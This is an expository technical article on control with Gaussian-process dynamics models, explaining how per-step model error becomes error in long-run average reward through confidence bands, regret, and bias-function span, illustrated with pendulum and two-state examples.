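# Control with Gaussian-process dynamics models: how model error becomes error in long-run average reward

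## Controllers that plan with a learned model, and what average reward measures

A controller is a program that reads the state of a machine and chooses its next input, such as a torque, a voltage or a steering angle. Controllers are traditionally designed from the machine's equations of motion. Without accurate equations, a controller can learn a model of the machine from recorded behaviour and plan with that. This is called model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that improve their choices through experience, with a numerical reward as the measure of success, and "model-based" means that the program uses a learned model to predict the results of its choices. A learned model is always slightly wrong, so the reward it predicts is slightly wrong too. Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models that attach an error bar to every prediction,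 make it possible to bound the error in the predicted reward.

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot is the usual small example. Its state is the rod's angle and turning speed, and its input is the motor's torque. The task is to swing the rod up and hold it upright. The *Pendulum* environment in Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated test problems, limits the torque to 2 newton metres in either direction. That is too little to lift the rod directly, so the controller has to swing it back and forth first.

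Time advances in short steps. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *NEORL*, a method for learning control from a single uninterrupted run, describe the machine by one equation:

x_{t+1} = f*(x_t, u_t) + w_t

Here x_t is the state at step t, u_t is the input, and f* is the true dynamics function, which gives the expected next state. The disturbance w_t is drawn anew at each step from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The function f* is unknown, but the designer chooses the reward r(x, u) and so knows it. In the Gymnasium pendulum, the reward is −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²), where θ is the angle from upright, ω is the angular speed and u is the torque. This is 0 when the rod is at rest upright with no torque applied, and about −16.27 at worst.

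A policy π is the rule the controller uses to pick its input from the state. Control engineers often minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and *NEORL* does the same. Every formula from here on uses reward, which is cost with its sign flipped.

### The learning loop

The controller learns in a loop. It first applies random inputs and records the state, the input and the next state at each step. It fits a model to these records and searches for a policy that would earn a high reward if the model were right. It then runs that policy on the real machine, adds the new records to the old ones and fits the model again.

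Sukhija and colleagues ran this loop on a simulated pendulum that they never reset to its starting position. They used model predictive control. At every step, a planner compared sequences of 20 future torques on the model, applied the first torque of the best sequence, and replanned from the resulting state. The controller refitted its Gaussian process every 10 steps and reached the best achievable long-run reward within about 1,000 steps. A second controller, which had the same kind of planner but used only the model's best guess and ignored its error bars, never reached that reward. The likely reason, familiar from other work on learned models, is that a planner looks for high predicted reward and so can choose actions whose reward the model overestimates.

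### Process noise and model uncertainty

The next state is hard to predict for two reasons. The first is process noise, which makes the rod end up in slightly different places even if the controller applies the same torque from the same state. The noise level is σ, and more data can improve the estimate of σ but cannot reduce the noise. The second is model uncertainty, which comes from not knowing f*. Where the controller has few records near a given state and input, written together as z, many functions fit the data but disagree about what happens at z. The Gaussian process expresses this uncertainty as a standard deviation σ_n(z) after n updates, which shrinks as records accumulate.

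Process noise causes no gap between predicted and actual long-run reward if the model includes noise of the right size. An error in the dynamics does cause a gap, and averaging over a longer time does not remove it, because the error repeats. A model that underestimates friction at a certain angle does so every time the rod passes that angle.

Gaussian processes came into this field because earlier models did not represent their own uncertainty well. A single fitted function gives essentially arbitrary predictions away from its data, with full confidence. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, called the resulting problem "model bias", which is unrelated to the bias function discussed below. Researchers had used Gaussian processes for dynamics since at least 2004, but those methods either gathered their data with random inputs, which is inefficient, or needed a second model of long-run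 value that worked poorly with many state variables. PILCO carried the model's uncertainty through the whole multi-step prediction and adjusted the controller by gradient. On a real cart with a freely swinging pendulum, it learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it from a total of 17.5 seconds of experience. Some of this speed came from treating model uncertainty as if it were noise, which ignores the repetition described above, as Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) explain in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*. They also note that the method works only in episodic settings.

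### Learning with and without resets

In episodic learning, the machine returns to a starting state at regular intervals. Much of the theory for Gaussian-process dynamics still assumes this. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) divides the run into episodes of fixed length and draws a new initial state for each. The Gymnasium pendulum also stops after 200 steps and restarts at a random angle. In nonepisodic learning, the run is never reset, so the controller has to continue from whatever state the machine is in. In *SOMBRL*, a later method for the same family of problems, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) describe nonepisodic learning as the hardest setting and the closest to learning in the real world, where a reset usually requires a person to pick up the robot.

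Occasional resets can substantially improve learning. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran four standard algorithms, none of which plans with a model, on five simulated robots for 3 million steps without resets. They repeated the runs with a small chance at each step, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, of a return to the start. On a swimming robot, the resets improved the final result of one algorithm, soft actor-critic, by 1,384 percent. The researchers traced the benefit of resets to two problems in the runs without them. A humanoid robot meant to stand up stayed stuck among a few low postures, although it could in principle have left them. The angle of the swimmer's front tip drifted to about −50 radians, some eight full turns, so the algorithm kept receiving values that were new to it. When the researchers wrapped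 all angles into a single turn, soft actor-critic improved by 1,027 percent without resets.

The second cause matters for Gaussian processes too. A pendulum that has made eight full turns is physically back where it started, but a model with an ordinary kernel and the raw angle as input would assign high uncertainty to that state, as if it were unexplored. Gymnasium's pendulum avoids this by supplying the cosine and sine of the angle.

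This way of learning does not work on some machines. The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, cannot get up once it has fallen, and Wan and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy when the machine can enter a bad state that it cannot leave. The pendulum does not have this problem.

### Average reward and the stationary distribution

Over an unending run the total reward is usually infinite, so totals cannot rank policies. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the standard answer to Ronald Howard's work of 1960: divide by the number of steps. The average reward of policy π on dynamics f is

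J(π, f) = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · E[ r(x_0, u_0) + … + r(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}) ]

where E is the expected value over the noise. Setting f to the true dynamics gives J(π, f*), the reward per step that the machine will really earn. Setting it to a learned model gives the prediction.

For a general nonlinear machine, this limit may not exist. Sukhija and colleagues therefore assume that the dynamics and policies are continuous and that no policy lets the machine's energy grow without bound. They prove that each policy then has exactly one stationary distribution, which is a distribution of states that one more step leaves unchanged. It gives the share of time that the machine spends in each region in the long run. J is the mean reward under this distribution, so it does not depend on the initial state.

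The test problem *Pendulum* in rl-csuite is a version of the pendulum task with no time limit. The reward is 1 when the rod is near upright and 0 otherwise, so average reward is the fraction of time the rod spends near upright. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that under some policy an upright rod has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step and a fallen rod has a 5 percent chance of getting back up. In the long run, falls and recoveries must balance. If s is the fraction of time spent upright, then 0.01 · s = 0.05 · (1 − s), which gives s = 5/6, or about 0.83.

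Two other measures are common. One is total reward over a fixed horizon, which suits a task that ends. The other is discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much, for some γ below 1. Dewanto and Gallagher give a useful reading of it: the discounted sum equals the expected plain total of a run that has a chance 1 − γ of stopping at every step. With γ = 0.99 such a run lasts 100 steps on average. The three measures give these values for the crude pendulum:

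| Measure | Rod starts hanging | Rod starts upright |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over 200 steps | 152.8 | 169.4 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 71.3 | 85.7 |
| Average reward | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Only the average reward does not depend on the starting state. *NEORL*'s setting needs this, because a machine that runs for months without a reset has no special state from which to judge it. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) criticizes discounting in continuing tasks because its solutions are sensitive to the distribution of initial states. Discounting is the right choice when the machine might shut down at any moment, with a probability that the designer can state. Otherwise the discount factor γ is arbitrary. Moving γ towards 1 brings the discounted problem closer to the average-reward one, but all the algorithms that Wan and colleagues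 tested did badly with large discount factors.

### Regret, and what the average leaves out

Average reward describes a fixed policy. During learning the policy keeps changing, and the usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost in comparison with earning the best achievable average from the first step:

R_T = T · J(π*, f*) − E[ r(x_0, u_0) + … + r(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}) ]

where π* is the best policy for the true dynamics. If regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per step tends to zero. Take 5/6 as the best average for the crude pendulum. A controller that leaves the rod hanging for 1,000 steps and then switches to the best policy loses about 850 units of reward, and over a million steps that is less than 0.001 per step. A controller that settles quickly on a policy worth 0.80 loses about 33,000 over the same period, and goes on losing.

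As the example suggests, the average does not reflect early losses, so two policies can have equal averages even if one takes ten times as long to get the rod up. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022) says that the criterion considers only the steady state and "overlooks transients". *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls policies that are optimal only on average "arguably not highly suitable in practice". The standard fix is to choose, among the policies with the best average, the one with the most favourable bias function, which records the total extra reward that comes from starting in a given state. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, built a learning algorithm that optimises the average first and then the bias. Regret also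 counts early losses, at least those that occur during learning.

Rare disasters are harder to deal with. A policy that earns 0.9 at every step has the same average as one that earns 1 on 999 steps out of 1,000 and −99 on the remaining one, but few owners of an expensive machine would consider the two equally good. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, propose to optimise the mean reward over the worst part of the stationary distribution instead. For the worst 0.1 percent of steps, that mean is 0.9 for the steady policy and −99 for the other. They acknowledge that this measure does not distinguish isolated bad steps from bad steps that arrive in clusters. A designer can add a large penalty for crashes to the reward, but enough ordinary reward will still offset a crash in the average, and the size of the penalty determines how much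 is enough.

### From a wrong model to a wrong prediction

Before a policy runs, its designer has only the model's prediction J(π, f). A simulation lemma bounds how far this prediction can be from J(π, f*), the value of the same policy under the true dynamics, when the model is wrong by a known small amount at each step. Sukhija and colleagues base the guarantees of *SOMBRL* on such a lemma.

In the crude pendulum, the size of the one-step error does not by itself determine the error in average reward. Suppose the model puts the chance of a fall at 1 percent per step and the true chance is 2 percent. The model then predicts an average reward of 0.83, but the true average is 0.71, so an error of 0.01 in a one-step probability becomes an error of 0.12 in the average. The error grows this much because a fallen rod stays down for 20 steps on average. If the rod had a 50 percent chance of getting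 up at each step, it would stay down for two steps on average, and the same mistake about falls would move the average only from 0.98 to 0.96.

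## The confidence band of a Gaussian-process model

Bounding the error in average reward requires first bounding the model's error at a single step. A Gaussian process provides this single-step bound as a confidence band around its mean prediction. Under certain assumptions, with high probability, the band contains the true dynamics f* at every input.

### Posterior mean and standard deviation

The designer of a Gaussian-process model first chooses a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that sets how closely the values of the unknown function at two inputs should agree. The most common choice is the RBF kernel, short for radial basis function:

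k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

The kernel equals 1 when its two inputs are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the length-scale ℓ. For Gymnasium's pendulum, the input z contains the cosine and sine of the angle, the angular speed and the torque. A separate Gaussian process models each component of the next state.

Suppose that after n updates the controller holds N records, with inputs z_1, …, z_N and measured values y_1, …, y_N of one component of the next state. The model's best guess at a new input z is the posterior mean μ_n(z), and its uncertainty is the posterior standard deviation σ_n(z):

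μ_n(z) = k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + s²I)⁻¹ k_n(z)

The vector k_n(z) holds the kernel values between z and each recorded input. The matrix K_n holds the kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, I is the identity matrix, and y is the list of measured values. The noise variance assumed in the model is s², normally set to σ². The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. The variance is k(z, z) without data, and the recorded data reduce it.

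With an RBF kernel, noise of standard deviation 0.1, and a single record, the variance at the recorded input is 1 − 1/1.01, so σ_n is about 0.10. One length-scale away, the kernel value is 0.61 and the variance is 1 − 0.37/1.01, so σ_n is about 0.80. Two length-scales away, σ_n is 0.99, close to its value of 1 without data. A hundred records at the same input would reduce σ_n there to 0.01, but σ_n one length-scale away would still be about 0.80, so the controller has to visit new states to learn about them.

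The measured values y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. For a given kernel, σ_n therefore depends only on where the controller has measured, and contradictory measurements do not raise it.

### The kernel's function space

Records alone do not limit what an arbitrary function does between them, so the band needs an assumption about f*. The usual one comes from the kernel. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For the RBF kernel this space contains weighted sums of bumps, f(z) = Σ a_i k(z, c_i), and the limits of such sums. The norm of a sum follows from

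‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(c_i, c_j)

The norm grows with a function's size and roughness. A single bump of height 2 has norm 2. Under the RBF kernel, a function that drops from 1 to −1 over one length-scale has a norm of at least 2.25, and one that makes the same drop over a tenth of a length-scale has a norm of at least 20.

Each component of f* is assumed to belong to this space and to have a norm of at most C, where C is known. Under the RBF kernel, the absolute value of each component is then also at most C. A machine's position may have no such limit, but Sukhija and colleagues point out that the designer can instead model the change in state over one step.

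### The uniform band

The standard result comes from work on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an input and tries to find the one with the highest reward. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f*(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ β_n σ_n(z) for every z and every n,

with β_n = C + σ √(2(Γ_N + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts, and Γ_N is the information gain, the most information that N records can provide about f*. The theorem sets s² slightly above 1, whatever the real noise level. For a machine with several state components, the designer can apply the theorem to each one, using δ divided by the number of components.

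The plausible set M_n contains every function that stays inside the band in all components, including functions far more jagged than the norm assumption allows. Sukhija and colleagues call a model well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, f* belongs to M_n after every update. Because β_n rises with n, the band can widen in places where the controller gathers no data. *NEORL* therefore also excludes any function outside the initial set M_0.

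### Why the multiplier grows with information

One of the two parts of the posterior mean's error comes from smoothing, which pulls the estimate towards zero where records are scarce. This part is at most C · σ_n(z), which gives the first term of β_n.

The other part comes from noise in the records, and Chowdhury and Gopalan bound it with an averaging argument. Scale the noise values ε_i to unit size, take any function g, and form the quantity exp(Σ ε_i g(z_i) − ½ Σ g(z_i)²). Its expected value never exceeds 1, provided that the controller picks each input before the corresponding noise occurs. The same holds for its average over functions g drawn from the Gaussian process. That average works out as exp(½ E²) / √det(I + K_n), where E measures the combined effect of all the noise on the fit. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with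 probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

E² ≤ ln det(I + K_n) + 2 ln(1/δ)

The log-determinant is at most twice the information gain, so E grows no faster than √Γ_N. Intuitively, noise can distort the fit in every independent direction that the data resolve, and d independent errors of equal size have a combined length proportional to √d.

For a model with noise variance s², the information gain after T records is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/s²) over all choices of T inputs. With s = 0.1, the first record under an RBF kernel contributes 2.31. A second record at the same input adds only 0.34, while one taken a length-scale away adds 2.08. How fast the total can grow depends on the kernel and on d, the number of state and input variables:

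| Kernel | Functions it describes | Γ_T grows no faster than |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear functions | d · log T |
| RBF | Very smooth functions | (log T)^(d+1) |
| Matérn with smoothness ν | Functions with limited smoothness | T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) · log T |

Chowdhury and Gopalan take their growth rate of information gain for Matérn kernels from 2009 work. Later analysis lowered the exponent to d/(2ν + d). For d = 4 variables and ν = 5/2, the exponent falls from 0.80 to 0.44, which makes regret guarantees much tighter.

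These rates describe long runs and are of little use for computing a band. With four variables and 1,000 records, (log T)^(d+1) is about 15,700, but the information gain from 1,000 records with noise 0.1 could not exceed about 2,300, even if the records were all unrelated to one another.

### Computing the band from the data

A controller that already has its records does not need the worst case over all possible inputs. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced the information gain with the log-determinant of the actual data. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, later obtained a slightly tighter version from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

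β_n = C + (σ/s) √(ln det(I + K_n/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The 2021 formula omits the division by s in the factor σ/s, so for small s it would give a band of almost no width around a single noisy measurement.

The band is valid for any s, but the choice affects its shape. The next table returns to the single record, with σ = 0.1, C = 2 and δ = 0.05:

| Half-width of the interval | At the recorded input | One length-scale away |
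|---|---|---|
| Uniform band, s = 0.1 | 0.52 | 4.19 |
| Uniform band, s = 1 | 1.60 | 2.04 |
| Bayesian 95 percent interval, s = 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.56 |

C = 2 already keeps f* between −2 and 2, so the half-width of 4.19 adds no information. The larger s gives a narrower band away from the data but a much wider one at the recorded input. Fiedler and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best choice of s is unclear.

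They also tested their band on 50 functions, with 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy values for each. The multiplier was between 4.2 and 5.0, depending on the kernel and on δ. The band contained the function every time, even with δ = 0.1, which permits one failure in ten. The data-based band was therefore still wider than necessary in this test.

### Bayesian intervals and fixed multipliers

The Bayesian interval in the last row of the table assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Given the data, 95 percent of such draws lie within 1.96 posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean at one chosen input. The uniform band instead treats f* as fixed and unknown, so the probability is over the noise alone, and the guarantee holds for all inputs and all updates at once. A function drawn from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel has infinite RKHS norm with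 probability one, which violates the uniform band's assumption that this norm is bounded.

A planner needs the uniform version because it tends to pick inputs that the model overrates. Many programs, however, use a constant multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues tested a multiplier of 2 on 100 functions of norm 10, again with 10,000 data sets each. On average, a function left the band somewhere for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with large differences between functions. The test was demanding because all the data lay between 0 and 1, while the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the data, a band with multiplier 2 covers only values from −2 to 2, and a function of norm 10 can go well beyond that. But a controller that explores is in the same position whenever it plans a path through states it has not visited.

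### When nobody knows the norm

Computing β_n requires a numerical value for C, the upper bound on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including its description as an energy that penalises rapid variation. They found no way to get a numerical bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

They also measured the effect of a wrong guess using SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a machine and tries only settings that are safe according to its band. With the true norm and δ = 0.01, none of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. With a norm of 2.5, which was too low, 1,338 runs did, and with the constant multiplier 2, 2,862 did. A very large C does not solve the problem, because the band may then be so wide that SafeOpt has no settings left to try.

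Finite data give only a lower bound on a function's RKHS norm, because the function may be rougher between the data points. If the values are exact, this bound is the norm of the lowest-norm function that passes through them, which a computer can calculate. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) calculates the bound on denser and denser grids and extrapolates to zero spacing. The extrapolation is justified if the function is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires. The method does not cover the RBF kernel. It also needs noise-free values, so it suits functions that a computer can evaluate exactly, such as a slow controller that an engineer wants to replace with a fast approximation, but not noisy measurements from a machine.

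For noisy data, *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating a lower bound on the norm from the data and adding a margin. This is reasonable practice, but the guarantee with probability 1 − δ then depends on the margin being large enough. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) still lists tighter certified bounds on the norm as an open problem.

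Another response is to avoid using the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, recommend basing safety on a limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a function's value per unit change in its input. They argue that engineers can derive such a constant from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as difficult as estimating the norm, and instead computes an over-estimate of the norm from data. The objection is strong when data are the only source of knowledge. For a motor with known torque and mass, a limit on the rate of change is much easier to justify than a value of C.

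### Kernels fitted to the data

The theorem also assumes that the kernel is known, whereas most users fit the length-scale to the same data used to train the model. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when the length-scale is wrong. If it is too long, the fitted model is too smooth for the real function. They generated 50 functions with length-scale 0.2 and fitted them with length-scale 0.5. For δ = 0.01, six of the functions left the band more often than the theorem allows, and for δ = 0.0001 thirteen did. These violations appeared with only one of the two methods they used to generate test functions, so a model can pass a calibration test because the test functions are too easy.

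They state that a length-scale that is too short preserves the guarantee because it allows more complex functions. This is true only if C also rises, since the same function can have a larger norm at the shorter length-scale. A bump with norm 1 in the space of the RBF kernel with length-scale 0.5 has norm 1.36 in the space with length-scale 0.2 for one variable, and 3.4 for four. Their test of this case produced no violations, presumably because the band was wider than necessary.

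For kernels that are wrong in other ways, they derived a wider band that allows for a known maximum difference between the true kernel and the assumed one. It contained every test function, but its average width was about 95, whereas a function of norm 2, like the example they plot for the correctly specified case, stays between −2 and 2.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) fit the kernel settings to the data, but their safety theorem assumes a well-calibrated model. The trained controllers had no safety violations in the tests, but poor calibration led to temporary violations early in training. Fitted kernel settings are least reliable when there is little data, which is also when a controller relies most on its error bars.

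### Noise that is not Gaussian

Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof holds for any sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose extreme values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with a stated variance. This includes normally distributed noise and bounded noise with mean zero, but may not include noise with occasional large shocks.

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) extends the band to several wider classes of noise, and to sub-Gaussian noise that is correlated over time. It calculates the error from missing data and the error from noise separately. In the standard band, C multiplies the whole of σ_n, including the part due to noise. For the single record with s = 0.1 and C = 2, this product adds 0.20 to the half-width at the recorded input, whereas the corresponding term in the new bound adds 0.02. Both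 bounds also add a separate noise term.

Knowing less about the noise widens the confidence band. The proof lays a grid over the input space. With 1,000 grid points, δ = 0.05 and a guarantee for one data set only, the multiplier on the noise term is about 4.8 if the noise is known to be sub-Gaussian and 200 if only its variance is known.

When the noise is bounded, a band can hold with certainty. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight band of this kind for functions with several outputs, in a form that existing planners can use. This band still requires a bound on the norm. None of these results covers errors in the recorded inputs. If a sensor misreads the pendulum's angle, z is wrong, but the theorem assumes that z is exact.

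### Old data from a machine that has changed

All the bands so far assume that f* stays the same. But motors weaken and tyres wear, so old records stop describing the current dynamics. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, explain why such changes break calibration. Old records pull the posterior mean towards the former dynamics. They also keep σ_n small, since σ_n does not depend on the measured values. The band is therefore narrow around a wrong mean, and it does not widen when new records contradict the old ones.

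Their analysis lets the dynamics change between episodes and adds a term to the error bound:

|f*(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z) + ξ D

Here μ and σ are computed from only the episodes that the controller has kept, f* is the current dynamics, and D is the total change in f* over those episodes, measured in the kernel norm. For a kernel with unit variance, the factor ξ is 2√(m(1 + σ²)Γ)/σ². In this formula, m is the number of episodes kept, Γ is their information gain, and σ without an argument is the process noise. With noise 0.1, ten episodes and an information gain of 20, ξ is about 2,800, so a change of 0.001 in norm widens the band by 2.8. The bound is far too loose to set error bars. The bound's β also keeps the factor σ from Chowdhury and Gopalan although the model uses s = σ, which makes the first term too small when σ is below 1. Neither problem affects the main conclusion that the error from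 drift grows with the age of the data.

The model can adapt to a changing machine by discarding old records. One algorithm discards all its records every H episodes, and another keeps only those from the most recent w episodes. A shorter memory lets the model adapt faster but leaves fewer records for each fit. The designer has to guess or tune the memory length, because the best choice depends on how fast the machine changes.

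Iten and colleagues compared both forgetting algorithms with SOMBRL, which keeps all its data. In the Gaussian-process test, the pendulum's maximum torque began to fall at the tenth episode and eventually reached half its original value. The forgetting algorithms recovered, while SOMBRL kept losing reward at a steady rate. The researchers then used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes for larger simulated robots and a real radio-controlled car that had to slide into a parking space. The car's maximum throttle began to decline at episode 14. By episode 30, the algorithm with periodic resets could still park the car, but SOMBRL could not. In the neural-network simulations, the forgetting algorithms also periodically moved their network weights partway back to random values. Those results therefore do not isolate the effect of discarding data, and the pendulum test is cleaner evidence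 of it.

All these experiments were episodic. For a machine that changes continuously during one unbroken run, Iten and colleagues leave the problem open.

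## The bias function, and when it is bounded

The confidence band limits a model's error in a single step. As the crude pendulum showed, the resulting error in average reward also depends on how long the machine takes to recover. The bias function measures this by comparing the total reward from different starting states.

### Definition and Bellman equation

Fix a policy π and dynamics f, and write r(x) for the reward r(x, π(x)) that the policy earns at state x. The bias function is

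B(x) = limit, as T grows, of E[ (r(x_0) − J) + … + (r(x_{T−1}) − J) ], with x_0 = x

The bias B(x) is the expected sum, over all steps of a run that starts in state x, of the reward minus its long-run average J. This sum is finite if the influence of the starting state fades fast enough. If B(x) = 10, the expected total reward over T steps is about TJ + 10 for large T.

Splitting off the first step gives an equation for B. The first term is r(x) − J. The remaining terms form the same sum, started from the next state x₊, so their expected total is E[B(x₊)]. Therefore

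B(x) + J = r(x) + E[B(x₊)]

This is the average-reward Bellman equation. Adding the same constant to B at every state leaves the equation true, so only differences in bias between states are meaningful.

### A two-state machine

Consider a machine that earns 1 per step when it works and 0 when it is broken. At each step a working machine fails with probability ε, and a broken one returns to work with probability δ. (In this section δ is the repair probability, not the failure chance of the confidence band.) Let S be the bias of the working state minus the bias of the broken state. The Bellman equation gives one condition for each state:

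working: J = 1 − εS

broken: J = δS

Solving them gives S = 1/(ε + δ) and J = δ/(ε + δ). After t steps, the probability that the machine is working is (1 − ε − δ)^t higher if it started working than if it started broken. These differences add up to 1/(ε + δ), so S is large when the starting state affects the machine for a long time.

A model that leaves out failures predicts an average reward of 1 for a machine that starts out working. The last column of the table shows the error in this prediction.

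| Failure ε | Repair δ | True average J | Bias difference S | Error of a model without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 16.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

The second row describes the crude pendulum, where "working" means "upright". Its S of 16.7 nearly equals the difference between the two 200-step totals given earlier, 169.4 and 152.8. In every row the error equals ε times S, and the general error bound follows the same pattern.

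The third row shows that good one-step predictions do not guarantee an accurate long-run average. The model is wrong by only 0.001 in one probability, yet it predicts twice the true average. This error is easy to make because 1,000 steps of data from the working machine have a 37 percent chance of containing no failure.

Without repair, the true average is 0 for every positive ε, because the machine eventually breaks and stays broken. At ε = 0, a machine that starts out working earns 1 per step forever. The average reward therefore jumps at ε = 0, so an arbitrarily small error in ε can change it by 1. If both ε and δ are zero, the machine's average reward depends on its starting state, and no single number J exists. Wang and Atia (2026) give an example of the opposite jump in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a state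 with reward 0 leads, with probability ε per step, to a permanent state with reward 1. The average reward from the first state is 1 for every positive ε and 0 at ε = 0.

### Bias and discounted value

The bias function resembles the value function of discounted reinforcement learning, which gives the expected discounted reward from each starting state. For a discount factor γ close to 1 the two are related by

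discounted value of x ≈ J/(1 − γ) + B(x)

The first term is the same for all states and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For the crude pendulum with γ = 0.99, it is 83.3, and the discounted values are 85.7 for an upright rod and 71.3 for a hanging one. With γ = 0.999, the first term rises to 833. The difference between the two discounted values changes much less, from 14.4 to 16.4, and tends to the bias difference of 16.7 as γ approaches 1.

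If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a discounted value is at most 1/(1 − γ), but this assumption alone does not bound the bias. For the machine with ε = δ = 0.001, the bias difference is 500, while the gap in discounted value at γ = 0.99 is 83. The constants in a discounted analysis are therefore small partly because discounting gives little weight to most of the recovery time.

### Span and diameter

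The span of a bias function is its largest value minus its smallest. It equals S for the two-state machine, and adding a constant to B does not change it. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) uses the fact that B(s) − B(s′) is the expected total of reward minus J, summed over the steps from state s until the machine first reaches state s′. A fallen rod in the crude pendulum takes 20 steps on average to get up and earns 0.83 less than J at each step, which again gives a difference of 16.7.

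In a problem with finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1, the span of the best policy's bias is at most the diameter D. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. The bound holds because a controller in the worst state could take the fastest route to the best state, arriving within D steps on average and losing at most 1 per step on the way.

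The diameter can be much larger than the span. In the crude pendulum, the diameter is 100 because an upright rod takes 100 steps on average to fall, although no controller needs to make the rod fall. Without repair, the two-state machine has an infinite diameter but a span of 1/ε.

A small diameter also does not guarantee that a poor policy's bias has a small span. Suppose a controller can stop or restart the machine in one step, so that the diameter is one step. With ε = 0.001, a policy that never stops the machine and attempts a restart only once in 1,000 steps still has a span of 500. To predict the reward of a particular policy, a designer needs the span of that policy's own bias.

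Span also limits how fast any algorithm can learn. For problems with finitely many states, the regret of Zhang and Ji's algorithm grows as the square root of the product of span and running time. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the span doubles the unavoidable regret. Their algorithm needs an upper bound on the span in advance.

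### Two conditions for continuous states

A pendulum or a robot has infinitely many states, and if its state can be arbitrarily large, so can its bias. Sukhija and colleagues handle this in *NEORL* with two conditions. Under the first, the machine returns from extreme states. Under the second, the effect of its earlier state fades once it has returned.

The drift condition uses an energy function V, also called a Lyapunov function, which is never negative and grows without limit as the state moves away from the origin. Under each policy there must be constants a < 1 and b such that

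E[V(x₊)] ≤ a · V(x) + b

At high energy, the reduction from the factor a exceeds b, so energy falls on average. At low energy, noise and control inputs may raise it by at most b on average. Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that the expected energy after t steps is at most a^t · V(x_0) + b/(1 − a). For the one-dimensional system x₊ = 0.9x + w with energy |x|, the constants are a = 0.9 and b = 0.8σ.

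*NEORL* also requires that V be uniformly continuous and that the size of the reward grow no faster than V. A uniformly continuous function grows at most linearly with distance, so these requirements exclude quadratic costs, the standard choice in control engineering, on an unbounded state space. The problem does not arise for Gymnasium's pendulum because the simulator caps the angular speed.

The minorisation condition concerns a "small set", which contains all states with V(x) ≤ L for some level L above 2b/(1 − a). It requires a number α > 0 and a fixed distribution ν such that, from every state in the small set, the distribution of the next state is at least α · ν everywhere. The next state is then a draw from ν with probability α, whichever state in the small set the system is in.

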